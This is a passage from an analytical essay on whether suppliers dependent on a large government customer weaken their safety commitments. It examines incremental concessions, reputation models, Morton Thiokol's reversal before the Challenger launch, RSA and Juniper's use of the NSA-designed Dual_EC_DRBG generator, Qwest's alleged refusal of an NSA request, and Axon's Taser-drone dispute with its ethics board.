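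This result needs two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that the threat is as credible for a small demand as for a large one. An agency that would cancel a contract over 15 km/h might not cancel it over 3 km/h. If the chance of losing the customer fell to 10% for each step, the expected loss from refusing a step would be $12.5 million, and the company would refuse every step. Splitting a demand therefore works best when the customer treats any refusal as defiance, or when each request comes with a contract renewal.

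The company must also be short-sighted, or believe each time that this request is the last. A company that looked ahead would add up the cost of all the concessions. If a single refusal settles the matter, refusing at the start has an expected cost of $62.5 million, compared with $200 million for accepting every request. Even if the agency repeated the same threat after each refusal, a company that refused all five times would expect to lose about $121 million. It would almost certainly lose the customer but would still be better off than if it had conceded every time.

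*Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) makes this argument more generally. People who repeatedly make errors that each do little harm can end up very far from what they would have chosen, including in how much they obey authority.

Earlier concessions can also make the next refusal harder. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client use an accounting method at the limit of what the rules permit. A year later the client goes slightly past that limit, and objecting would mean questioning last year's decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it. By the fourth, both are hiding what they have done. An engineer who has already approved 43, 46 and 49 km/h would face the same difficulty in objecting to 52.

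The experimental evidence for this effect is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes experiments in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities to cheat started small and grew. But other researchers have found that people were more likely to commit a serious act of bribery when the chance came all at once. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a 2009 paper by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, reported that people overlook others' misconduct more readily if it develops gradually. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on its Many Co-Authors page that a direct replication had failed and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. The arithmetic above does not depend on these experiments, since a company that considered the five steps one at a time could accept them all with a clear conscience.

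Gradual concessions are easy to miss unless one compares the latest version of a rule with the original, not just with the previous version. A commitment with a sharp boundary is harder to weaken gradually than one that depends on degree. A company that promises never to sell armed drones would notice the first exception, but one that promises "adequate" testing could cut its test programme by 5% a year without ever clearly breaking its word.

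### Regulatory capture, compulsion and agreement

Regulatory capture is when an industry gains influence over the agency that regulates it. In the cases here, the pressure runs the other way, from a government buyer to a company that changes its own rule. Something close to capture happened in auditing. In June 2000 the SEC proposed strict limits on the consulting that accounting firms could do for companies they audited. The large firms lobbied hard and greatly increased their political donations, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to accept something weaker. The final rule let the consulting continue, as long as companies disclosed the fees.

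Capture and dependence can exist together. A navy that relies on one shipyard might overlook the yard's safety violations and also press it to launch ships sooner. One can tell the two apart by asking whose rule changed. If the government relaxed a public rule because the company wanted it to, that points to capture, but dependence may be the explanation when a company relaxes its own rule to satisfy the government.

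If a law requires a company to remove a restriction, the company must do so even if the government buys nothing from it. The distinction between legal compulsion and dependence is less clear when an official only hints at using a legal power. The company still has a choice, but the possible use of that power is part of L.

A company may also just agree with its customer. Many people who work for defence suppliers want the armed forces to succeed, and an agency may have good arguments for its request. If the agreement doesn't depend on the money, the company should keep the new rule after the customer leaves, and companies with no government sales should find the same arguments persuasive. But dependence may also produce the agreement, through what Emerson called cost reduction.

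### When a reputation for firmness pays

The main objection to the whole argument is that a reputation for keeping commitments is worth money, so even a company that cares only about profit will often refuse. A company that gives way once may find other customers asking for the same treatment, and it may lose buyers who chose it because of its rules. In the model, C includes the value of that reputation. If conceding would do another $60 million of damage to it, the left side of the inequality rises from $200 million to $260 million, and even the company with a 40% customer refuses.

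Schelling makes the same point about countries. After Rome failed to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal, it asked the Volciani, a people in Spain, to join it against Carthage. They refused, telling the Romans to look for allies where no one had heard of Saguntum.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out when this kind of reputation can survive. In their model, a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market, and if one does, the monopolist either accepts it or starts a price war that hurts both of them. A price war is worthwhile only if it scares off later competitors, so the monopolist will not fight the last one. Everyone knows this, so fighting the second-to-last competitor achieves nothing either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

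Kreps and Wilson found that a small amount of doubt changes the result. In one of their examples, competitors think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist enjoys price wars, and none of them enters until the last three rounds, however many rounds there are. An ordinary monopolist fights early challenges to look like one that enjoys price wars. If it gives in, competitors treat that as proof of weakness and keep entering.

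Refusing a demand is a supplier's equivalent of a price war. Customers may be unsure whether the company sincerely values its safety rule or would drop it for enough money. That doubt can protect even a company that cares only about money, as long as it has never given in. The result also holds when a single competitor gets repeated chances, which is closer to the position of a supplier with one large customer.

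In Kreps and Wilson's model, however, the monopolist takes a loss in each fight but is still there for the next round. A supplier that refuses its main customer may lose that customer for good, and a reputation for firmness is of little use if it has no other customers. The companies that benefit most from such a reputation have many other customers, so they aren't very dependent in the first place. The objection is therefore strong for companies like the one with a 10% customer and much weaker for those that sell almost everything to one agency.

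For reputation to restrain a company, other people also have to see what it did. Kreps and Wilson assume that later competitors observe every earlier move. If a company removes a usage restriction in a confidential contract, its other customers may never find out, and its reputation won't suffer. Even when a good reputation is valuable to the company, the managers making the decision may get little of the benefit. Moore and colleagues doubt that a distant and uncertain risk of disgrace can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client.

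Some evidence from auditing supports the objection. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how audit offices treated their large clients, whose departure would lose them the most fees. Among companies in possible financial distress, the offices were more likely to warn that the larger clients might not survive. They also seemed to give larger clients less freedom to manipulate their earnings. The offices might have been stricter because an auditor's reputation suffers more if a big client collapses without warning. But an audit office usually has other clients, so this is another case in which a company's reputation matters to its other customers.

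The customer may also have a reputation to protect. In a second version of their model, Kreps and Wilson made each side uncertain about the other. Each may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if both are virtually certain to lose money in the short run. A government that buys from thousands of suppliers may have more to gain from looking tough than any one of them does. It might therefore punish a refusal even if doing so costs it far more than the disputed clause is worth, and a supplier that judged the threat only by the clause's value would set p too low.

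## A rocket supplier reverses its safety advice: Morton Thiokol and NASA, 1986

Morton Thiokol, the only maker of the space shuttle's booster motors, advised NASA on the evening of January 27, 1986, not to launch Challenger the next morning, but reversed its advice by about 11 p.m. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Within a month the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, had questioned many of the people involved under oath, so there is much more evidence about their reasons than in most cases where a supplier gives way to a customer.

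The safety commitment here was a professional's power to refuse certification. Thiokol had to certify before each flight that its motors were ready, and NASA's managers said that night they would not launch against the company's advice.

### The O-ring problem

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The pressure at ignition bent the joints slightly open, so the rings had to move and fill the gap within a fraction of a second, before hot gas could burn through. Cold rubber is stiff and responds slowly. Thiokol's engineers had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then pulled the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

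The evidence from earlier flights was less clear. On the coldest of them, in January 1985, the rings were at about 53°F. Hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and left the grease behind it "black just like coal", according to Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who inspected them. But a launch at 75°F had also left some soot, and many joints at temperatures in between had none.

### The evening of January 27

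NASA had postponed the launch that day because of high winds, and forecasters expected about 26°F at the new launch time. NASA raised the issue of the cold first, early in the afternoon, when a manager at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters, asked whether Thiokol had concerns about the temperature. The company's engineers in Utah met and decided that the cold was a concern.

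At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, people in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a conference call. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained why they were worried. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA wait until the O-rings were 53°F or warmer. Thiokol expected them to be 29°F the next morning. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

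Marshall's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who was in charge of the boosters, argued that the data did not show that cold caused the leaks. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Some witnesses remembered him asking whether he should wait until April to launch. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, and that he meant a 53°F limit could delay launches for months. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

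At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but they took half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said managers would have to decide. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Mason polled only the managers (Lund, Kilminster, himself and the head of the space division), and all four supported launching.

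When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A Marshall manager asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. McDonald told the NASA managers beside him that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The officials with final authority over the launch testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

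### Proving it safe or proving it unsafe

Thiokol normally had to persuade Marshall that its motors were safe. McDonald testified that Marshall's reviewers had questioned him in detail about even very minor defects, and he thought they were right to do so. On January 27 the engineers were instead trying to prove that a motor would fail. Lund told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and added, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

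This change could decide the outcome because the evidence was inconclusive. With such evidence, a supplier should refuse if it has to prove that a launch is safe, but agree if it has to prove that the launch is dangerous. A company can therefore reverse its advice without falsifying data or learning anything new.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met the second standard, since any "proof" that every joint would fail would have been wrong. Most of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight. The engineers could show only that the cold made failure more likely.

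Lund, Boisjoly, McDonald and another engineer, Brian Russell, testified that Marshall had reversed the burden of proof, though Lund said he didn't notice this until several days later. Kilminster disagreed, saying NASA had simply asked Thiokol to look at the data again.

The managers had technical reasons for changing their minds. In earlier tests, Thiokol had cut pieces out of O-rings to see how much they could lose and still seal. The results suggested that a ring could survive three times the damage seen in January 1985. The managers also argued that if the cold slowed the first ring, the second was already in position to seal the joint.

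Both arguments had weaknesses. Since 1982 NASA had classified the joint as one whose second ring was not a reliable backup, and the astronaut Sally Ride, another commissioner, asked why Thiokol had relied on it. The tests behind the safety margin did not reproduce the movement of a cold joint. Lund acknowledged that Thiokol had never fired a full-size motor below 40°F. He also agreed that he would have refused to launch at 9 or 10°F, so he accepted that cold could make the motor unsafe but had no data showing at what temperature the danger began.

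A supplier can properly change its advice after reconsidering old data. Kilminster said the damage margin was the only evidence Thiokol had not already discussed on the call, and that the company had possessed it all along. But Boisjoly and Thompson, two of Thiokol's leading experts on the joint, still objected. Mason believed some of the other engineers had changed their minds, but he didn't ask them. Lund was left to represent both engineering and management, a conflict that NASA later created an independent technical authority to prevent.

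### What Thiokol stood to lose

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Commission based this conclusion on testimony about the call and did not work out what a refusal would have cost the company. Other evidence shows that the company had a lot of business at stake.

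Thiokol won the booster contract in 1973, when NASA estimated its value at $800 million, and was still the sole supplier in 1986. By then, analysts put its revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, a figure the company did not dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. Thiokol would have struggled to replace that business, because the shuttle accounted for well over half of the country's production of large solid rocket motors in 1984, according to *Space Shuttle* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

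The company was also negotiating its next contract, for 120 to 180 motors. Talks had begun about two weeks before the launch, and a NASA official expected them to finish about two weeks after it. McDonald was at Marshall for contract negotiations earlier in the week before the launch, then flew to Florida.

NASA had meanwhile decided to look for a second supplier, and four rival companies were interested. GAO dates the announcement to January 21, six days before the conference call, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in late December. Either way, Thiokol's executives would have known by the time of the call that NASA wanted to end their monopoly. A NASA official told the newspaper that the executives "were not pleased", and that the prospect of competition had already helped lower Thiokol's asking price. The announcement therefore gave NASA some bargaining power over Thiokol, at least on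 price.

However, Thiokol was in no immediate danger of losing the business. NASA planned to reserve at least half of the next contract for it and would not pay a competitor's start-up costs. A company spokesman said that a rival would need at least five years to start taking work from Thiokol. NASA could not buy the motors anywhere else in the meantime, so each depended on the other.

GAO warned that a sole supplier may have little incentive to fix quality and safety problems, because the government cannot easily take its business elsewhere. It had found documents indicating potentially serious problems at Thiokol's plant, which had had several fires and explosions in two years.

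Boisjoly had made a similar complaint in October 1985, less than four months before the launch, when he was on a team trying to fix the O-rings. He wrote that the company was starving the team of support because managers apparently felt that the booster programme "is ours for sure, and the customer be damned". NASA was then pressing Thiokol to work faster and was sending an engineer to Utah to help. So the customer was pushing for more attention to safety, and Boisjoly blamed the slow response on managers who felt too sure of keeping the programme.

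Thiokol's commercial penalty after the accident was small. In 1987 it agreed to give up $10 million of its fee, about 3% of a year's revenue from NASA. It kept the contract, and the company and its successors supplied the booster motors until the shuttle retired in 2011. Its managers could not have known in advance that the penalty would be so small.

### The evidence against a commercial motive

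Thiokol's managers denied that business considerations had affected the decision. Mason told the Rogers Commission that cost pressure "definitely had no bearing on it", and that nobody in the private discussion had mentioned the launch schedule. He did say the company took pride in having supported every launch so far. He thought Marshall was testing Thiokol's reasoning as it usually did. Kilminster said he had not felt significant pressure to change his mind. Both men said nobody had called them from outside to urge a launch.

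They had obvious reasons to say this after seven people had died. But the engineers who opposed the launch didn't report any talk of contracts either. Boisjoly, McDonald and Russell all said they felt pressure from the reactions of Marshall's managers on the call. Their accounts are evidence that the customer influenced the decision, but they neither show nor rule out that Thiokol was afraid of losing money. Thiokol's managers had spent years trying to satisfy Marshall. They would have known the contract mattered without mentioning it, and they might not have recognised its effect on their own judgment.

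Hardy's promise not to launch over Thiokol's objection is harder to reconcile with coercion. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation. Mason said he understood that he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision. Lund was less sure, saying he couldn't predict what NASA would do because Thiokol had already voted against launching and NASA "didn't accept it". A customer may leave a supplier free to refuse while making it clear that it doesn't want a refusal.

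A short delay would not have disrupted NASA's plans much. One of Marshall's managers expected mornings to reach the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch. McDonald suggested waiting until the afternoon, but NASA had already rejected that because of conditions at an emergency landing site overseas. A permanent limit of 53°F would have been much more disruptive, since NASA hoped to fly 24 times a year, including on winter mornings. This may explain why Marshall reacted so strongly to a request that might have meant waiting only two days.

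Knowingly risking a booster failure would have made little commercial sense for Thiokol. Refusing to approve the launch would have annoyed Marshall during contract talks, but NASA would have needed years to replace the company. A failure could have ended the shuttle programme and Thiokol's business with it. Executives weighing these risks calmly should have refused unless they thought a failure extremely unlikely. If the contract affected their decision, it probably did so by making them more willing to believe that the launch was safe.

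### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. People see a result their design did not predict, nothing terrible happens, and they come to treat the result as normal. They then judge the next abnormal result against this looser standard, and each decision can seem reasonable to the people making it. Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to protect a schedule or a contract.

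The history of the joint fits this description well. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had expected it to close. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol did not think the problem was serious, and NASA kept the design. Neither organisation had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The Rogers Commission found that when the gas began to damage them in flight, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In 1985 Mulloy placed a formal launch restriction on the shuttle because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row.

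Boisjoly had accepted some of this reasoning. In July 1985 he warned Lund in a memo that a joint failure could kill the crew. Yet he thought it acceptable to keep flying in ordinary conditions, because the second ring would probably seal if the first failed early enough. In August Thompson recommended that flights stop until Thiokol had improved the seals, but he got no formal reply.

In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers were following their usual rules on January 27 when they demanded figures to support a technical claim. Boisjoly believed that the cold was dangerous but admitted that he couldn't quantify the effect, and the soot from the 75°F launch seemed to be evidence against his view. Under those rules, an engineer with only a qualitative argument would have been at a disadvantage even if NASA had not been Thiokol's customer.

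Normalisation explains why Thiokol and NASA had kept flying with damaged seals, and why intelligent people could sincerely think that one more launch was safe. It explains the reversal less convincingly. Years of normalisation had not stopped Thiokol from advising against the launch at the start of the evening, and Mason said that everyone in the room had then agreed with that advice. The main thing that happened between that advice and its reversal was the customer's objection. Marshall's demand for figures may have been routine, but Marshall usually made that demand of people claiming that a motor was safe.

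Vaughan's explanation is also compatible with some influence from dependence. A supplier learns what damage is acceptable partly from the customer that reviews its work. If that customer provides most of a division's business, the division's managers have another reason to adopt the customer's standards.

### Which premises the case supports

The case clearly supports one of the five premises, that Thiokol depended on NASA, although NASA also depended on Thiokol. It gives fairly strong support to another, that NASA had power over the company's decisions. Thiokol's managers changed their advice within about half an hour of hearing Marshall's objections, with little new evidence and over the continued opposition of two of their leading experts.

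Only some people at NASA wanted Thiokol to weaken its safety commitment. Mulloy and Hardy disputed the 53°F limit, but a Marshall manager had asked about the cold in the first place. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of Thiokol's concern. Marshall's director said he would have objected had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. This was easy to say after the accident, but the testimony suggests that Thiokol accommodated the managers it dealt with every day, and that more senior people at NASA might have backed a refusal.

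The case does not settle whether Thiokol gave way because it feared losing business. The commission came close to that conclusion when it found that management acted to accommodate a major customer, but people can also accommodate a customer out of trust or habit. Lund said that he had "great confidence" in the people at NASA after working with them for a long time. The contract talks and the search for a second supplier make a commercial motive plausible, but there is no direct evidence of one. We also cannot check whether Thiokol would have given a small customer the same answer, because only NASA bought shuttle boosters.

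The harm premise has the best support. The commission found that a joint in the right booster failed. Launching in warmer weather would probably have saved the crew, though the joint's design would still have been dangerous on later flights.

Challenger is famous because the launch ended in disaster, so it can't show how often dependent suppliers give way. If Thiokol had repeated its first recommendation, NASA would probably have launched a few days later, and few people outside the programme would have heard about the argument. Thiokol's own history doesn't help much either, because Mason could not recall the company ever having advised against a launch that NASA wanted before then.

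## Suppliers to intelligence agencies and police: RSA, Qwest and Axon

Outsiders know about suppliers to intelligence agencies mostly from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own denials, rather than from inquiries like the one that followed the Challenger accident. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's own, reportedly paid the encryption company RSA to favour suspect software. The former head of the telephone company Qwest said the NSA had punished it for refusing a request. The Taser maker Axon ignored its own ethics advisers without any known demand from the police.

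### RSA and the NSA's random number generator

In December 2013, Reuters published *Secret Contract Tied NSA and Security Industry Pioneer* (Menn, 2013), which reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the NSA, the default in BSAFE. Other companies used the BSAFE toolkit to build encryption into their products. Menn's sources were two people familiar with the contract, which nobody has published.

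Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A random number generator turns a small amount of real randomness into a long stream of numbers. It keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to compute each output and then the next state. Some outputs travel over the internet unencrypted, so it must be impossible to work out the state from an output.

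Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. In simplified form, if the state is s, the generator outputs sQ and uses sP as its next state. An eavesdropper who sees sQ can't find s. But suppose the designer knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

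The designer can multiply the visible output by d to get the next state, and then predict every later number. The real generator drops part of each output, but recovering the missing part takes at most 65,536 guesses. Nobody can tell from P and Q whether someone knows d.

In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) describe an experiment in which they and other researchers replaced the points with ones for which they knew d, then attacked encrypted connections made with several toolkits. One version of BSAFE took at most about two seconds to break on a small computing cluster, and another took about an hour.

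The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal encryption standards, approved the generator and three others in June 2006. A NIST cryptographer had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague replied that Q could be generated another way, but that the NSA had blocked the idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. That method would have made it much harder for the designers to know d.

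In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers announced that the generator might contain a back door. NIST kept it in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the generator and removed it from its draft guidance in April 2014 (NIST, 2014). *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators* (Barker, Feldman and Witte, 2015) made the removal final in June 2015.

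### What the payment was worth to RSA

RSA Security had revenue of $310.1 million in 2005, according to its annual report, including $27.5 million from the division that sold BSAFE. The reported $10 million payment equaled about 3% of the company's annual revenue but 36% of the division's. The 10% disclosure rule would not reveal this kind of dependence within a division. The division's sales had fallen by 3% that year, and it was competing with free software. Changing a default probably costs little, so most of the $10 million may have been profit, compared with about $45 million in pre-tax profit for the whole company.

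RSA (2013) "categorically" denied having made a secret contract to put a known flawed generator into BSAFE. It said that it had made the generator the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and that users could always pick another. It also said it had never made a contract intending to weaken its products. All of this could be true even if RSA took the money, because RSA didn't mention a payment and denied only that it had knowingly agreed to use a flawed generator.

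Dark Reading's *RSA chairman calls for global intelligence community reforms* (2014) dates the payment to 2006. If RSA had already chosen the default in 2004, the money probably didn't cause that choice, though it may have rewarded it or discouraged the company from changing it.

RSA's conduct after August 2007 is harder to defend. The generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, its output was measurably biased, and experts were now warning of a back door. RSA said it relied on NIST to settle the matter and kept the generator as "an option". According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the generator was still the default until September 2013.

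In *RSA Conference Keynote Address*, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2014), said the company made Dual_EC_DRBG its default generator to meet the government's certification rules, because the market for its encryption tools was "increasingly limited to" the federal government and companies selling to it. But NIST had approved three other generators. Microsoft and Cisco also included Dual_EC_DRBG in their products but made other generators the default, so certification doesn't seem to have required RSA's choice.

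The main argument in RSA's favour is that the NSA may have deceived it. Several former employees told Menn that officials had presented the generator as an advance in security. Most of the engineers from RSA's original laboratory had left by then, and business managers handled the deal. If those managers thought the generator was safe, they didn't knowingly weaken anything. But an offer of $10 million to make a slow generator the default should have made them wonder why the NSA wanted it. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that he had expected nobody else to use it because "it looks ugly, it's really slow", which is hard to reconcile with the NSA paying RSA to make it the default.

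RSA's reputation doesn't seem to have suffered much. At least nine speakers withdrew from its 2014 conference, according to ASIS International's *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference* (2014), but Coviello told the audience that there were more than 550 speakers and that the event was likely to be the biggest ever.

### The same generator at Juniper

Juniper Networks, which makes networking equipment, added Dual_EC_DRBG to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. The reason became public in 2021, when Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* reported that the Defense Department had made the generator a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected back door and some were worried, but the company, reassured by NIST's approval, went ahead to satisfy a large customer.

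In 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Juniper's systems and changed the value of Q, which potentially let them read its customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015. The US military also used Juniper's firewalls, so the Defense Department may have exposed its own communications.

This account comes from three unnamed employees and a former US intelligence official. Juniper did not answer detailed questions, and the department declined to discuss the relationship. If the account is right, it is better evidence of a compromise than the RSA case, because Juniper knew about the warning and the customer attached an explicit condition. But it is weaker evidence about dependence, since NetScreen's customers included major banks and nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies, and Juniper may have given in to a customer it could have managed without.

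### Qwest's refusal

In April 2007 a Denver jury convicted Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, of 19 counts of insider trading. According to CBS News, he had sold $52 million of Qwest shares before the company admitted it would miss its revenue targets. In court papers unsealed that October, he claimed that the NSA had retaliated against Qwest.

*Documents*, a news report on the papers, says that Nacchio went to NSA headquarters on February 27, 2001, to discuss a $100 million project. He maintained that the agency also asked for something he believed was illegal, and that he repeatedly refused. The government blacked out the request wherever it appears in the papers. In July the NSA gave the contract to other companies.

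According to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*, Nacchio's lawyer, Herbert Stern, said that the NSA asked Qwest for customers' telephone records after the attacks of September 2001. Nacchio refused, Stern said, because the authorities would not use any legal process to get them. Stern also said that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had complied. He was not a neutral source, but USA Today had also reported in 2006 that AT&T and Verizon helped the NSA while Qwest balked. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* noted that AT&T and Verizon faced several lawsuits over their alleged cooperation.

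Nacchio had a strong interest in claiming retaliation. His defence was that when he sold his shares, he expected secret government contracts to improve Qwest's results, so he needed to explain why the contracts never came.

The figures give Nacchio's account little support. Qwest had publicly predicted revenue of at least $21.3 billion for 2001, according to *U.S. v. Nacchio* (McConnell, 2008), and its own analysts had warned that it might fall $900 million short. A $100 million project would have closed only a ninth of that gap, even if the NSA had paid for all of it in one year. Nacchio may also have been expecting other secret work.

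Prosecutors disputed that there had been any retaliation, and the lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", according to emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie or Just Misunderstand* (2007). Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the alliance that won the NSA contract, according to a document quoted in emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio*, so it had not lost the work entirely. But this minor role may still have been much less than Qwest had hoped for.

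No court decided who was right, because the trial judge kept the retaliation claim from the jury and the appeals court agreed that the classified evidence was irrelevant. Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that an executive with material information he can't disclose must not trade at all, whether the information is good or bad news. The appeals panel ordered a new trial for a different reason, but the full court upheld the conviction in 2009.

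The papers therefore show that Qwest hoped for a contract that went to others, but not that the NSA was punishing the company. According to one of Nacchio's own filings, he and a colleague left the February meeting optimistic about revenue from the NSA. If so, he doesn't seem to have expected the refusal to cost Qwest anything.

Even if Nacchio's account is true, Qwest is a weak counterexample to the claim that dependence compromises safety. The project was worth less than 0.5% of a year's revenue, and Qwest's lawyers reportedly thought the request was illegal. We would expect a company to refuse when it depends little on the customer and could be sued for agreeing. The other telephone companies also had millions of private customers, so if they did comply, a different view of the law or of the national emergency seems a more likely explanation than fear of losing NSA contracts.

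### Axon and its ethics board

Axon set up a board of outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. In 2019 it decided not to put face recognition on its body cameras. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists this among the decisions the board influenced. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, and supported laws to control licence plate readers. So a company that depends on the police as a group accepted some limits on what it sold them, though it is unclear how many sales it gave up.

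In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial and began writing a public report on it.

A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed Taser drones as a way to stop such shootings (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The drones would have cameras that could stream live video, and Axon would station them in schools and other public places. The board had warned Axon for years against real-time, persistent surveillance, and its members had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement.

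Axon had already paused the project when nine members resigned on June 6. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a public discussion. Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, replied that this was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He also asked why Axon was hurrying, since it could not have had a product ready for a couple of years.

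Axon broke a promise to consult the board, but there is no sign that a police force asked it to. The drones seem to have been an idea that the chief executive liked and put forward when the public was desperate for a solution. Dependence on the police could still have had an indirect effect, since a company that sells mostly to them will tend to look for solutions they can buy. The board had tried to counter this by insisting that Axon treat the community as its ultimate customer.

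The pause also shows that public criticism can stop a project within days, at least for a while. The digital rights group EFF (2022) described the plan as thwarted "for now". Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

The 2019 decision wasn't permanent either. Axon later returned to face recognition in a trial. Whether that was a compromise depends on why it changed course. If the software now makes far fewer false matches, Axon has new evidence about that danger. But better accuracy doesn't resolve the board's objection to constant surveillance, and it might make the surveillance more effective.

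### Applying the tests for a compromise

| Test | RSA's default | Qwest's refusal | Axon's drone plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there new evidence about the danger? | Yes, from 2007, and it favoured dropping the generator | None known | None known |
| Would a small customer have got the same? | Probably not | No sign that Qwest would have agreed for anyone | No customer is known to have asked |
| Who decided? | Business managers | The chief executive, reportedly on legal advice | The chief executive, despite the ethics board |
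| Does the timing suggest pressure? | Unclear, because the dates conflict | The contract went elsewhere five months after the alleged refusal | It followed a school shooting, not a contract deadline |
| Did the company disclose it? | It announced NSA work, but not the reported payment | No, the claim emerged years later | Yes, immediately |

Only RSA looks much like a company that compromised for a customer, and its case is uncertain because its managers may not have known they were weakening anything.

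RSA's case also shows that checking who else got a change isn't always a good test. RSA gave every BSAFE customer the same default, which would normally count in its favour, but an intelligence agency that wants to read other people's messages would want everyone to have the weak generator. A more useful test is whether RSA would have made a slow, widely criticised generator the default at a small bank's request, which is hard to imagine.

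Disclosure can also mislead if it covers the relationship but not its terms. Computerworld's *Report NSA secret payments RSA fuels encryption controversy* notes that RSA announced in March 2006 that the NSA had chosen BSAFE for a classified project. RSA could therefore say it had never hidden the relationship, but its customers had no way of knowing that the NSA might have paid for their default settings.

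### The bias towards known scandals

All these cases became public through circumstances that most suppliers never face. Snowden leaked documents, Nacchio went on trial, hackers broke into Juniper, and Axon had advisers who were free to criticise it in public. If Nacchio hadn't sold his shares, we might know much less about what he says happened at NSA headquarters.

A supplier that quietly refuses a request usually leaves nothing for a journalist to find. The customer has no reason to advertise the refusal, and secrecy rules may forbid the supplier from mentioning it. Nothing goes wrong afterwards, so nobody investigates. Famous cases therefore tend to overrepresent concessions, especially ones that ended badly.

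The effect can be large. Suppose government customers make 1,000 requests to weaken a safety rule, and suppliers agree to 300 of them. If 10% of the concessions become public but only 1% of the refusals do, we hear about 30 concessions and 7 refusals. Suppliers then seem to agree 81% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

The bias could also run the other way. Companies like to publicise refusals that make them look principled, while a concession may stay hidden in a confidential contract forever. If 10% of 700 refusals become public but only 1% of 300 concessions do, we hear about 70 refusals and 3 concessions, and suppliers seem to give way 4% of the time instead of 30%. Classified work hides both refusals and concessions, so nobody knows which bias is stronger.

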